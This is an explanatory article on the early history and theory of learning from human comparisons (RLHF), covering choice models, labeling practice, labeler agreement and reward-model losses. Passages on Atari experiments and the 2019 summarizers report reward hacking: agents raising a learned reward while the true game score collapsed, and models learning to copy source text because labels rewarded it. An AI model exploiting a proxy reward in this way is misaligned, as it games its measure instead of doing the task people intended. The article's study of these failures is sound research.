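# Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Comparisons: The Early Work and the Theory of Pairwise and K-wise Learning

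## Background: language models, rewards and models of choice

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine learning system on people's judgments of its output, for tasks where nobody can write a formula for good output. In the version researchers developed for language models between 2019 and 2022, people compare several texts that a model has written for the same prompt. A second network learns from these comparisons to predict which text people will prefer, and a training algorithm then adjusts the language model until its texts score highly on the second network. OpenAI used this method to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. From 2023, researchers developed a mathematical literature on how many comparisons the method needs and under what assumptions it gives good results.

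### Generating text as taking an action

A language model is a rule that gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the tokens so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

$$\rho(x_0 \cdots x_{n-1}) = \prod_{k=0}^{n-1} \rho(x_k \mid x_0 \cdots x_{k-1})$$

Pretraining fits the network to a large body of existing text by raising the probability of whichever token came next. A program generates new text by drawing a token from the network's distribution over next tokens, appending it and repeating. A pretrained model is therefore good at continuing text the way such text usually continues, which is different from writing a good summary.

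Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, pointed to two mismatches between this training and how the network is used. First, the network's context is always human-written during training, but in use it has to continue its own words, so early errors accumulate. Second, the network is trained on one word at a time, although readers care about the whole text. To address these mismatches, Ranzato and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a reward, a number that scores the results of its actions. The program's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. In their setup, the network is the policy, choosing the next word is an action, and the reward is given once the text is complete.

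Most of the theory treats the whole response as one action, which is simpler for many purposes. The policy π gives each possible response y to a prompt x a probability π(y|x). Theory papers call x the state and y the action. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected reward, which is the average of r(x, y) over prompts from some collection and responses from π.

In chess or an Atari game, the rules determine the reward r. No such rule exists for summaries, but a person can read the article and say which of two summaries is better. Having people judge every response during training would take too long. The 2019 experiments described at the end of this section used 2 million responses in a single training run, and at ten seconds each, one person would need more than 5,500 hours to judge them all. Researchers instead collect a few thousand judgments, fit a reward model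 that predicts them, and use that model to score the millions of responses.

One more concept is needed, because a policy that chases a reward can drift a long way from ordinary language. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy π and the reference policy ρ from which training started:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}\right]$$

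The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under ρ. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. If a prompt has only two possible responses, and training shifts their probabilities from 0.5 each under the reference policy to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. The order of the policies matters, and swapping them in this example gives about 0.51 nats.

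### Models of choice

People are not perfectly consistent judges, so a model of their choices has to say how often they will prefer one response to another. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed the standard answer for pairs in 1952, in a statistics paper on ranking by paired comparison. Each item has a hidden score, here its reward, and

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

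The log odds of preferring one response to another equal its reward minus the other's. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred, and as the gap grows, the higher-reward response becomes nearly certain to be preferred. The common logistic version of the Elo chess rating works the same way, with a reward gap of 1 corresponding to about 174 points.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached the same form in 1959 from an axiom about choice in general, which implies that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. With K options, the probability of choosing a given one as best is the exponential of its reward divided by the sum of the exponentials of all K. Robin Plackett extended this to complete rankings in 1975. His ranking is a series of such choices: pick the best item, remove it, pick the best of the rest, and carry on until nothing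 is left. With the items numbered in the order of the ranking, and in the notation that Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, use with small changes, the Plackett-Luce model is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \cdots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

With K = 2 it reduces to Bradley-Terry.

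Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards 1, 0 and −1. The exponentials are 2.718, 1 and 0.368.

- A beats B in a pairwise comparison with probability 2.718 / 3.718 = 0.731.
- A is the best of the three with probability 2.718 / 4.086 = 0.665.
- Once A is gone, B beats C with probability 1 / 1.368 = 0.731.
- The full order A, B, C therefore has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486.

Even with rewards this well separated, a labeler who behaves exactly as the model assumes will return the "correct" ranking slightly less than half the time. The reverse order, C, B, A, comes up about 2.4% of the time. The ranking probabilities are consistent with the pairwise ones. A is ahead of B in three of the six possible orders, with probabilities 0.486, 0.179 and 0.066, which add up to 0.731, the same as the probability that A beats B in a direct comparison. This agreement makes it reasonable to ask whether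 a ranking can be split into pairs, a question that theorists gave considerable attention in the 2020s.

Now add 100 to every reward. Each exponential grows by the same factor, e¹⁰⁰, which cancels from the top and bottom of every fraction, and all the probabilities stay as they were. Comparisons thus carry no information about the absolute level of the reward. If people only ever compare responses to the same prompt, the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, so the data cannot show whether the answers to one prompt are better than the answers to another. (Multiplying is another matter. Doubling the rewards to 2, 0 and −2 raises A's chance against B from 0.731 to 0.881, so under the model the spread of the rewards reflects how consistently people choose.)

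### Comparisons in games and simulated robots

Researchers had been training agents on human ratings and rankings for years, mostly on small problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the idea up to deep networks. Labelers watched two clips of an agent's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and marked one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. A network assigned a reward to each moment of a clip, and the sum of these rewards was the clip's score in the Bradley-Terry formula. The researchers modified the formula to include a 10% chance that the labeler answers at random, because people still make mistakes when one clip is much better than the other. They also rescaled the learned rewards to an average of zero, since the comparisons don't determine the rewards' overall level.

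The agent learned while the labels came in, and it needed feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with the environment. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Human labels were between half and fully as efficient as labels from a perfect simulated judge, except on one task where they did better. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, where the budget was 5,500 comparisons. With human feedback the agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, but in the driving game Enduro it beat the same algorithm trained on the real score, apparently because labelers rewarded any progress toward overtaking. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so the finer differences deserve little weight. In the best-known demonstration, which had no true reward, a one-legged simulated robot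 learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour.

The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues gathered them all at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned strange behavior. In Pong, it learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless volleys.

These label counts were small compared with the thousands of hours of play that an Atari agent needs. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 labels were estimated to cost about \$36, compared with \$25 for computing. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) describes the same method less favorably, as one that takes thousands of labels and constant human supervision while the policy learns, which is also accurate for Atari.

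Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tried to learn more from each hour of human time. A comparison provides little information (by their estimate, a few hundred bits per hour per person), and an agent that explores at random may never do anything worth comparing. So they first trained the agent to imitate recorded play by an expert, then collected comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. Across nine games they used at most 6,800 labels, and about 1,000 were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine. In most of these experiments, however, a program that read the true game score supplied the labels. When they hired people instead, the results were usually similar but clearly worse in three games.

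They also froze finished reward models and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. They saw no lasting failure of this kind when fresh labels arrived during training. Such failures can be detected in Atari by checking the predicted reward against the true game score, but text has no true score to check against.

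### Reinforcement learning on text

Meanwhile researchers in language processing had been using reinforcement learning with rewards that a computer could calculate. The two favorites compare a generated text with a reference text by a human writer, and both count n-grams, runs of n consecutive words. BLEU, from machine translation, mainly measures what share of the output's n-grams also occur in the reference, with a penalty for output that is too short. ROUGE, from summarization, is at bottom a measure of recall:

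$$\text{ROUGE-}n = \frac{\text{n-grams of the reference that also occur in the summary}}{\text{n-grams in the reference}}$$

Papers often also report a version that averages recall with precision, and ROUGE-L, which uses the longest shared subsequence of words. If the reference is "the minister did not resign", the summary "the minister did resign" has a ROUGE-1 of 0.8 because it contains four of the reference's five words. "She stayed in office" has a ROUGE-1 of zero because it contains none of them.

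Ranzato and colleagues trained directly on BLEU and ROUGE-2. Starting from a random policy would not have worked, because choosing among 10,000 words at every step allows far too many possible sentences. They instead started with a network already trained to predict the next word and gradually shifted its training toward these metrics. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) applies the same approach to a much larger system, combining next-word training with a reward called GLEU, a substitute for BLEU that works better on single sentences.

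Training of this sort tends to overwrite what the network learned from data, which does harm when the reward is only a rough guide to quality. To counter this, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, kept a frozen copy of the pretrained network, treated its next-token probabilities as a prior policy, and maximized the reward minus the KL divergence from that prior. The idea came from KL control, a branch of control theory. They tested it on melodies and on strings that encode molecules, with hand-written rules as the reward, and listeners found the resulting tunes more pleasing than those of the pretrained network. They did not test it on prose, but the penalty became standard in later work on language models.

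Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) brought human judgments into the training of translation systems in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. Students judged 800 German-to-English translations, some rating each on a five-point scale and others choosing the better of each pair. Agreement between raters was about the same for ratings and comparisons (0.23 and 0.24 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect), and correcting for each rater's habits raised the figure for ratings to 0.28. A reward model fitted to ratings improved the translation system by 1.1 BLEU points over a baseline of 27.0, and one fitted to comparisons improved it by 0.8. This is a counterexample to the view that comparisons are always better than ratings, but the study used only 400 distinct pairs and measured the improvement with BLEU rather than human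 judgments.

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) tested ROUGE as a reward against human ratings of 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 news articles. ROUGE is decent at ranking whole systems when averaged over many articles, but a reward has to score single summaries, and there its rank correlation with the human ratings was below 0.3. More than half of the summaries with good ROUGE scores were not good by the raters' standard. Böhm and colleagues then converted the ratings into pairs and fitted a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula. Its correlation was 0.505, against 0.487 for the same network fitted to the ratings as plain numbers. This slight advantage for pairs concerns only how the model was fitted, because nobody had been asked to compare two summaries.

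They used the learned reward to train a summarizer that selects sentences and passes them to a separate, fixed network for rephrasing. Three readers scored its output on 20 articles at 2.20 out of 3, compared with 1.75 for the original version, which was trained with ROUGE as its reward. The new version, which also had a cap on length, had lower ROUGE scores. The size of the gain is uncertain with so few readers and articles, but the weak correlation would lead one to expect a gain.

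### The 2019 procedure

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI combined the two lines of work, at the same time as Böhm and colleagues but independently of them. They took the learned reward from the work on games and the KL penalty from Jaques and colleagues, and applied both to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's pretrained language model. They trained it to continue passages in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Their procedure has four steps.

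1. Sample. Draw a prompt from a collection and let the language model produce four responses to it.
2. Compare. A labeler picks the best of the four. Offering four rather than two spreads the effort of reading the prompt over more responses.
3. Fit a reward. Take a copy of the language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it so that the responses people chose score higher than the rest.
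4. Optimize. Train the language model by reinforcement learning, with an algorithm called PPO, to produce responses that score highly, minus a charge for KL divergence from the starting model.

In some experiments Ziegler and colleagues repeated the steps during training, sampling from the partly trained policy and refitting the reward model. The choice in step 2 is K-wise with K = 4, but only the first factor of the Plackett-Luce product applies because people choose the best option instead of ranking all four. Much of the appeal came from starting the reward model from a pretrained network, since a network that can already process language should need far fewer labels to learn what people like in it.

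The main works up to 2023, in order:

- 2017: Christiano and colleagues trained Atari players and simulated robots on comparisons of clips.
- 2018: Ibarz and colleagues added expert demonstrations. Kreutzer and colleagues trained a translation system on human ratings and preferences.
- 2019: Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on human choices. Böhm and colleagues learned a reward for news summaries.
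- 2020: Stiennon and colleagues trained larger models to summarize Reddit posts.
- 2021: Wu and colleagues extended the approach to whole books, and Nakano and colleagues to answering questions with a web browser (WebGPT).
- 2022: Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained a general assistant. Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a policy pushes a reward model too far.
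- 2023: Zhu and colleagues proved bounds for learning from pairwise and K-wise comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

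## How human comparisons were collected

A reward model learns people's preferences only from the labels, so a lot depends on who the labelers are, what they see on the screen and how quickly they must answer. OpenAI's researchers changed all three between 2019 and 2022, partly because they were disappointed with the labels for their first summarization experiments.

### Four responses, two responses, whole rankings

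In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues got their best-of-four choices from Scale AI, a company that sells human labeling. For summarization, the prompt was a news article from CNN or the Daily Mail, or a post from the discussion site Reddit, cut to 500 tokens, and each summary could have up to 75 tokens. The Reddit dataset is called TL;DR, short for "too long; didn't read", after the heading that posters put on their own summaries. The labelers received short instructions and about 100 example comparisons made by the researchers. According to the instructions, a good summary is useful, gets the important points right and makes sense on its own, and a bad one adds things that aren't in the text.

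Under these limits, a labeler who picks the best of four summaries reads at most 800 tokens. The choice settles three pairs, since the winner beats each of the others, but it doesn't show how the labeler would have ordered the three losers. Comparing three separate pairs on three different posts would take up to 1,950 tokens of reading. The separate pairs can provide more information (at most 3 bits, against 2 for a choice among four), but less per token read.

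*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reduced the number of summaries per post to two but asked labelers to do more. Before seeing the post, labelers read each summary on its own and wrote down what they took it to mean, which exposed ambiguities that readers who already know the story tend to miss. They then compared the two summaries and rated on a 9-point scale how confident they were that one was better. The reward model learned only from which summary they chose. The team used the confidence ratings for quality control, for instance to select the comparisons on which it tested its reward models.

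For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had labelers rank four to nine responses to each prompt to collect comparisons faster. Labelers scored each response from 1 to 7 and then ranked them all, with ties allowed. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. With about 33,000 training prompts, this gives roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs.

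However, 36 pairs from one ranking give less information than 36 separate judgments. If the labeler misreads the prompt, the mistake affects all 36. A ranking also forces people to be consistent. Someone who judges pairs one at a time may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but a ranking can't record that cycle, so the data will look more consistent than the labeler's opinions are.

### Why the 2019 team gave up ratings

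Ziegler and colleagues started with ratings from 1 to 10, but ran into several problems with them. Ratings can carry more information than a choice between responses, because they show how far apart the responses are as well as which is better.

Two good labelers often used the scale differently. They would put the responses in roughly the same order, but one person's 5 was another's 7, so the team had to normalize the scores before pooling them. Then there was the matter of catching careless workers. Scale did this by mixing in benchmark questions to which it already had trusted answers. When most scores are 7s and 8s, a worker who never reads the text and always enters 7 will be close to the trusted answer most of the time. (Someone who picks at random among four responses is right only a quarter of the time, which is much easier to spot.)

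The scores also drifted. As the policy changed during training, labelers adjusted to its new responses, so an 8 late in the run didn't mean the same thing as an 8 at the start. Choosing among responses on the same screen doesn't depend on labelers keeping a fixed standard. Finally, experiments on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as numerical scores.

This is a report of practical experience, not a measured test of the two formats. It doesn't conflict with the 2018 translation study by Kreutzer and colleagues, which found ratings about as reliable as comparisons. Those raters judged a fixed set of translations, so their standards didn't have to follow a changing policy, while Ziegler's team had a model that kept changing and a large pool of freelancers whom they never met.

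Comparisons don't fully prevent drift either, because labelers can change their minds about what makes a summary good. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons in most batches between a reference summary written by a person and one from their supervised baseline, a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. If labelers' criteria had shifted, the share preferring the reference should have changed, but it stayed roughly constant. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists drift among the common errors in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits.

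Stiennon and colleagues still used ratings on 7-point scales to evaluate finished models, particularly on news, where direct comparison was awkward because some models wrote summaries half as long as others.

### Offline, online and batched collection

The simplest scheme is offline collection, in which labelers finish judging samples from the starting model before policy training begins. Its weakness is that training moves the policy away from the starting model, toward responses unlike any the labelers have judged. Online collection addresses this by sending labelers samples from the current policy throughout training and updating the reward model as their answers arrive.

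Ziegler and colleagues planned the flow of labels in advance. Before episode n of policy training (an episode is one prompt and one response) they wanted to have

$$l(n) = N_r^0 + (N_r - N_r^0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N_\pi}\right)^2\right)$$

labels, where N_r⁰ is the number of labels before policy training starts, N_r is the final number and N_π is the total number of episodes, 2 million. Halfway through, the squared term is 0.25, so three quarters of the additional labels should be in. A run that starts with 10,000 labels and ends with 60,000 would need 47,500 by that point. New labels come in at twice the average rate at first, and the rate falls steadily to zero at the end.

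Training paused whenever the labelers fell behind schedule, and the system kept at least 1,000 questions outstanding so that they always had work. After fitting the first reward model, the system fitted 19 more, each starting from the original language model and using all the labels collected so far. The refits were evenly spaced by number of labels, so about half of them fell in the first 30% of training, which is presumably when a policy changes fastest.

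Online data collection was hard to run because data collection, reward modeling and policy training all depended on one another. A bug in any of them broke the whole run, and the researchers often had to switch back to offline training to find it. The effect on label quality was a bigger problem. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), Scale typically had about 30 minutes to return a label, so some of a poor worker's answers could already be in the reward model by the time Scale's checks identified that worker. The benchmark questions also became less useful during training. They contained samples from the original model, so as the policy moved away from it, workers could in principle tell the test questions from the real ones.

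Online collection brought no noticeable gain in the style experiments. Ziegler and colleagues call it important for summarization, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. In their introduction they say that labelers preferred the online TL;DR model to the offline one 71% of the time, while their table of human evaluations gives 64%. On news articles the figure is 65%. They also warn that training runs vary a lot and that repeating them with human labels was too expensive. In the same table, the TL;DR model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. The extra labels are unlikely to have made the model worse, so if chance differences between runs can produce a 60–40 result, a 64–36 result is not strong evidence. The team had also expected to need online collection, so they gathered even the offline labels with the same fast turnaround, and the offline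 model never had the benefit of slower, more careful labeling.

They recommended batched collection. Researchers label a large batch, fit a reward model, freeze it and train the policy, then label samples from the new policy and repeat the process. Each batch can take days instead of minutes, which leaves time to check the work, and the team can debug one part of the system at a time.

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues adopted what they call "offline" collection, in which no labels arrive while a policy is training. According to their appendix, they trained successive reward models on about 11,000, 42,000, 47,000 and 65,000 comparisons. The batches mixed reference summaries with samples from several generations of models. They had no systematic plan for which models to sample from and chose what seemed best at the time. They think a simpler scheme would probably work as well.

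### The summaries that copied

The 2019 summarization experiments show what can happen when labels go wrong. Ziegler and colleagues trained models with 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 labels and compared them with several alternatives, including a supervised model fine-tuned on human-written summaries, the same model after further training on 60,000 labels, and lead-3, which copies the first three sentences of the text. For each pair of systems, three labelers judged summaries of 1,024 texts, and the majority decided. The results for the model with 60,000 labels are below.

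| Opponent | Wins on TL;DR | Wins on CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model (GPT-2) | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised model | 97% | 80% |
| Supervised model plus 60,000 labels | 80% | 74% |
| Human reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| Lead-3 | 45% | 40% |

The model's summaries beat human-written ones 96% of the time but, oddly, lost to summaries made of three copied sentences. The researchers found that the model was also mostly copying. It took 71% of the sentences in its TL;DR summaries and 98% of those in its CNN/Daily Mail summaries whole from the source text.

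The copying was selective. On TL;DR, the summary opened with the same three words as the post 28.3% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post began with "hi", "hello" or similar. On news articles, the rate was 77.6%, but only 1.4% when the article had an uninformative opening. Ziegler and colleagues call the models "smart copiers". They add that GPT-2 already skipped such openings before the training, so this skill can't be credited to the reward model.

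Copying did make the summaries more accurate. The authors checked 30 texts from each dataset and found the model's summary accurate on 26 for TL;DR and 29 for CNN/Daily Mail. The starting model was accurate on 6 in each dataset, the supervised model was accurate on 8 and 19, and the supervised model further trained on labels was accurate on 11 and 20. This last model copied far fewer whole sentences (6% and 30%) and had the best ROUGE scores of the models they trained, but it often swapped names or merged sentences into false statements.

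The authors offer two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. They asked labelers to penalize inaccuracy but did not ask them to penalize copying. The starting model sometimes copied, and its summaries were accurate when it did. Labelers rewarded those summaries, so the model learned to copy more. If so, the labels were sound, but the researchers had left something out of the task description.

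This doesn't explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to summaries by people. In OpenAI's post, the researchers disagreed with that preference and said they found the reference summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message. Their second explanation is that labelers wanted to work quickly, and checking whether a summary copies the text is much faster than judging whether it is good. Labelers would then have followed the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." If so, the labels measured something other than quality, the model learned it faithfully, and the hurried online quality control failed to catch it.

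Evidence from the following year supports each explanation in part. The labelers whom Stiennon and colleagues trained themselves again clearly preferred lead-3 to the CNN/Daily Mail references, rating it 6.23 against 5.54 on a 7-point scale. Much of the gap came from length, since lead-3 was about 50% longer. Adjusted to equal length, it scored 5.68. The researchers then reviewed 143 of these judgments and closely examined the 20 in which a labeler had rated lead-3 at least three points higher. In 13 of the 20, the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that wasn't in the article. This is probably because the references are "highlights" from the news sites, written for readers who have already seen the headline. Stiennon and colleagues concluded that their labelers had been reasonable. The 2019 labelers may therefore have been more right about news summaries than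 the researchers thought at the time.

The evidence for this suspicion is stronger for Reddit posts. In 2019, labelers preferred lead-3 to the posters' own summaries 97% of the time, but in the 2020 evaluations simple copying did poorly on TL;DR. The comparison isn't perfect, since the 2020 team had removed very short and low-quality reference summaries, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a complete reversal.

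The 2020 team also worked with labelers differently. They hired people through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, and paid by the hour rather than per comparison, so labelers earned nothing extra by rushing. During paid training, new labelers saw which summary the researchers had chosen in some comparisons, and why. The team kept those who met minimum standards for speed and agreement, and let the weakest performers go. They also answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room and held office hours. The process took thousands of labeler hours and a lot of researcher time.

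### How often people agreed

To measure agreement, Ziegler and colleagues had five labelers answer 5% of all questions. Two of the authors later answered 100 of these questions for each of two tasks, TL;DR and sentiment (continuing a passage in a positive style).

Agreement on the best of four and agreement on a pair are not directly comparable, because random choices would agree 25% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. The last column below corrects for this by subtracting the chance rate from the agreement rate and dividing by 100% minus the chance rate, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

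| Who and what | Agreement | Chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, sentiment: labelers with each other | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| 2019, sentiment: author with labeler | 44% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 2019, sentiment: authors with each other | 62% | 25% | 0.49 |
| 2019, TL;DR: labelers with each other | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
| 2019, TL;DR: author with labeler | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| 2019, TL;DR: authors with each other | 61% | 25% | 0.48 |
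| 2020, TL;DR: labeler with researcher | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
| 2020, TL;DR: researchers with each other | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| 2022, instructions: labelers with each other | 73% | 50% | 0.45 |

Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 paper gives inconsistent figures for agreement between authors and labelers. The appendix table has 44% for sentiment and 38% for TL;DR, as above, but the main text has 38% and 46%. Those match the appendix's figures for agreement between labelers, so the main text probably uses the wrong row.

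It makes some difference which is right. If the appendix is correct, labelers on TL;DR agreed with one another more often than with the authors, which is what one would expect if many of them were using the same shortcut. (The evidence is weak, though, since the figure for authors has a standard error of 5 points and the gap is only 8.)

On the corrected scale, the researchers agreed with one another about as much in 2019 as in 2020, while the labelers agreed with the researchers more in 2020. The tasks were not identical, but this is roughly what the training and the chat room were meant to produce.

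The 77% figure for 2020 slightly overstates agreement across the data. It comes from comparisons between summaries by one small supervised model, the part of the data that researchers had labeled most. Across the whole training set, Stiennon and colleagues estimate 73% agreement between labelers and researchers, and 72% among labelers. Agreement ranged from about 65%, when the least proficient labelers compared two samples from the same trained policy, to about 85%, when the best labelers compared the easiest pairs. Researchers did little better than labelers on the hardest pairs, but when they discussed the pairs first, they agreed about 95% of the time.

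Some of this disagreement would occur even if all labelers had the same taste. Suppose they follow the Bradley-Terry model with identical rewards, and each prefers the better response with probability p. Two labelers agree when both pick the better response or both pick the worse one, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². They agree 61% of the time when the reward gap is 1, 73% when it is about 1.65, and 79% when it is 2. The agreement rate therefore depends on both the pairs and the labelers, and it should fall as a policy improves and its samples become more alike.

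Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. They still usually collected one label per pair, because the same money then bought labels for three times as many pairs. Low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than confident ones, but including them was better than leaving them out. Dropping the labelers with lower agreement didn't help either.

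Some newer datasets keep several labels for each comparison. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four such datasets and converts their labels into "soft" labels, which record the share of people who preferred each response. A 3–2 split and a 5–0 split then give the model different training targets, whereas a majority vote would give it the same target for both.

### Which disagreements are worth keeping

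Stiennon and colleagues released their comparisons, which Gooding and Mansoor (2023) used in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* to study how much agreement a dataset should have. On one pair of summaries, 22 votes split 11 to 11, and on another all 22 favored the same summary. Gooding and Mansoor drew four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each and fitted a 13-billion-parameter reward model to each set. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one had a spread of levels, and one was drawn at random.

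The set with a spread of agreement levels gave the most accurate reward model on 1,267 other comparisons, and the low-agreement set gave clearly the worst. Gooding and Mansoor also compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. For factual consistency, the high-agreement model's scores matched the expert ratings best, with a rank correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.35 for the model trained on a spread. For coherence, the model trained on a spread did better, with a correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.35 for the high-agreement model. The low-agreement model's scores had a slightly negative correlation with coherence.

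Their explanation is that people agree most when one summary is plainly worse, and a reward model trained only on such pairs learns to spot obvious faults. The harder pairs, on which labelers disagree more often, show finer differences in quality. With 2,000 comparisons per model, the exact figures should be treated with caution, but the main finding fits Stiennon's experience that discarding uncertain labels hurts. It also means a team that selects its data for high agreement may end up with a worse reward model.

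Some disagreement is just error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise when it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or slips, which researchers should find and fix. Disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience is signal, and researchers should record it. The 2019 labels probably had plenty of noise, since better instructions and closer contact with labelers raised agreement.

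*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large project where people and AI models curated preference data together, reports that some preferences stay ill-defined even under a structured labeling protocol. When the team mixed pairs with opposite preferences, the reward models tended to rely on superficial features such as text formatting. Clear, verified labels improved the models on every benchmark the team tested.

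Other authors doubt that more careful labeling would resolve disagreements among labelers. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) analyzes repeated labels and finds that opinions often form separate clusters instead of scattering around an average. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many labelers had no real preference about the question. If labelers' values differ, training them will not make them agree, and the Bradley-Terry model with a single reward is the wrong model.

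The choice of format also remains open. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites 2026 work by Ali and colleagues in which the rating scale and the handling of disagreement affected the trained model's behavior. Some researchers have returned to collecting grades, but combine them with pairwise comparisons. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), six experts assigned quality levels to responses in role-play conversations. Two experts may both prefer the first response, yet one rates the pair good and normal while the other rates it good and bad. A plain comparison would record the same answer from both. The team removes labels that logically contradict each other and trains its reward model to predict the remaining spread of grades. This keeps some of the information that Ziegler's team lost when it dropped the 10-point scale, but it relies on a few experts whose work the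 researchers can check.

Ziegler and colleagues suspected that asking labelers to choose the best of several flawed summaries was the wrong task. If one summary contains an error and another misses the main point, two careful people can disagree about which is worse. The researchers suggested asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary or to correct it, because people who disagree about the worst fault may still agree that both are faults. Skywork-Reward-V2 similarly criticizes current preference data, which contain the two responses and the verdict but usually not the difference that decided it.

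## How a reward model is fitted to comparisons

Fitting a reward model is ordinary supervised learning. The network scores the responses a labeler saw, a loss function measures how badly those scores predict the labeler's choice, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. OpenAI's researchers used nearly the same network from 2019 to 2022, but they used three loss functions because they collected labels in three formats.

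### From language model to reward model

GPT-2 reads a text token by token and computes a vector at each position. In the version that Ziegler and colleagues used, the vector has 1,280 entries, and the last layer turns it into a score for each of 50,257 possible next tokens. The reward model replaces this layer with one that multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results to get a single score. The new weights start out random, so the first scores are meaningless. But the vector already reflects much of what the language model has learned about text, and training adjusts the older layers along with the new one.

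Stiennon and colleagues started from their supervised baseline and drew the new layer's weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/(d + 1), where d is the number of entries in the vector. The score is a sum of d terms, so this variance gives the initial scores roughly the same spread in small and large models. Results still varied with the initial weights and the order of the data, so they trained each reward model with 3 to 10 random seeds and kept the one that did best on held-out comparisons. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used reward models with 6 billion parameters even for a policy with 175 billion, because this saved compute and training a 175-billion-parameter reward model was sometimes unstable.

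Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards, so researchers set it by convention. Ziegler's team shifted and rescaled the output to have mean 0 and variance 1 over responses from the original language model, because the scale could otherwise have changed each time they refitted the reward model during a run. Stiennon's team only shifted the output, so that the human-written reference summaries scored 0 on average. Because they didn't rescale it, a difference between two rewards can still be read as log odds. For example, they found that some reference summaries they had filtered out of their dataset scored more than 0.5 worse on average, which means odds of about 1.6 to 1 against them. With the 2019 rescaling by Ziegler's team, a difference of 0.5 is half a standard deviation and can't be converted to odds so directly.

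### Three losses

For a choice of the best of four, where b is the response that the labeler picked, the loss is

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}\right]$$

The fraction, called a softmax, is the probability of the labeler's pick under Luce's choice model. The loss is small when the reward model's scores make that pick likely. Ziegler and colleagues printed the formula without the minus sign, which must be a slip, because minimizing the printed version would lower the scores of the chosen responses. The loss assumes that all labelers share one reward function and that the odds of picking one response over another don't depend on the other two.

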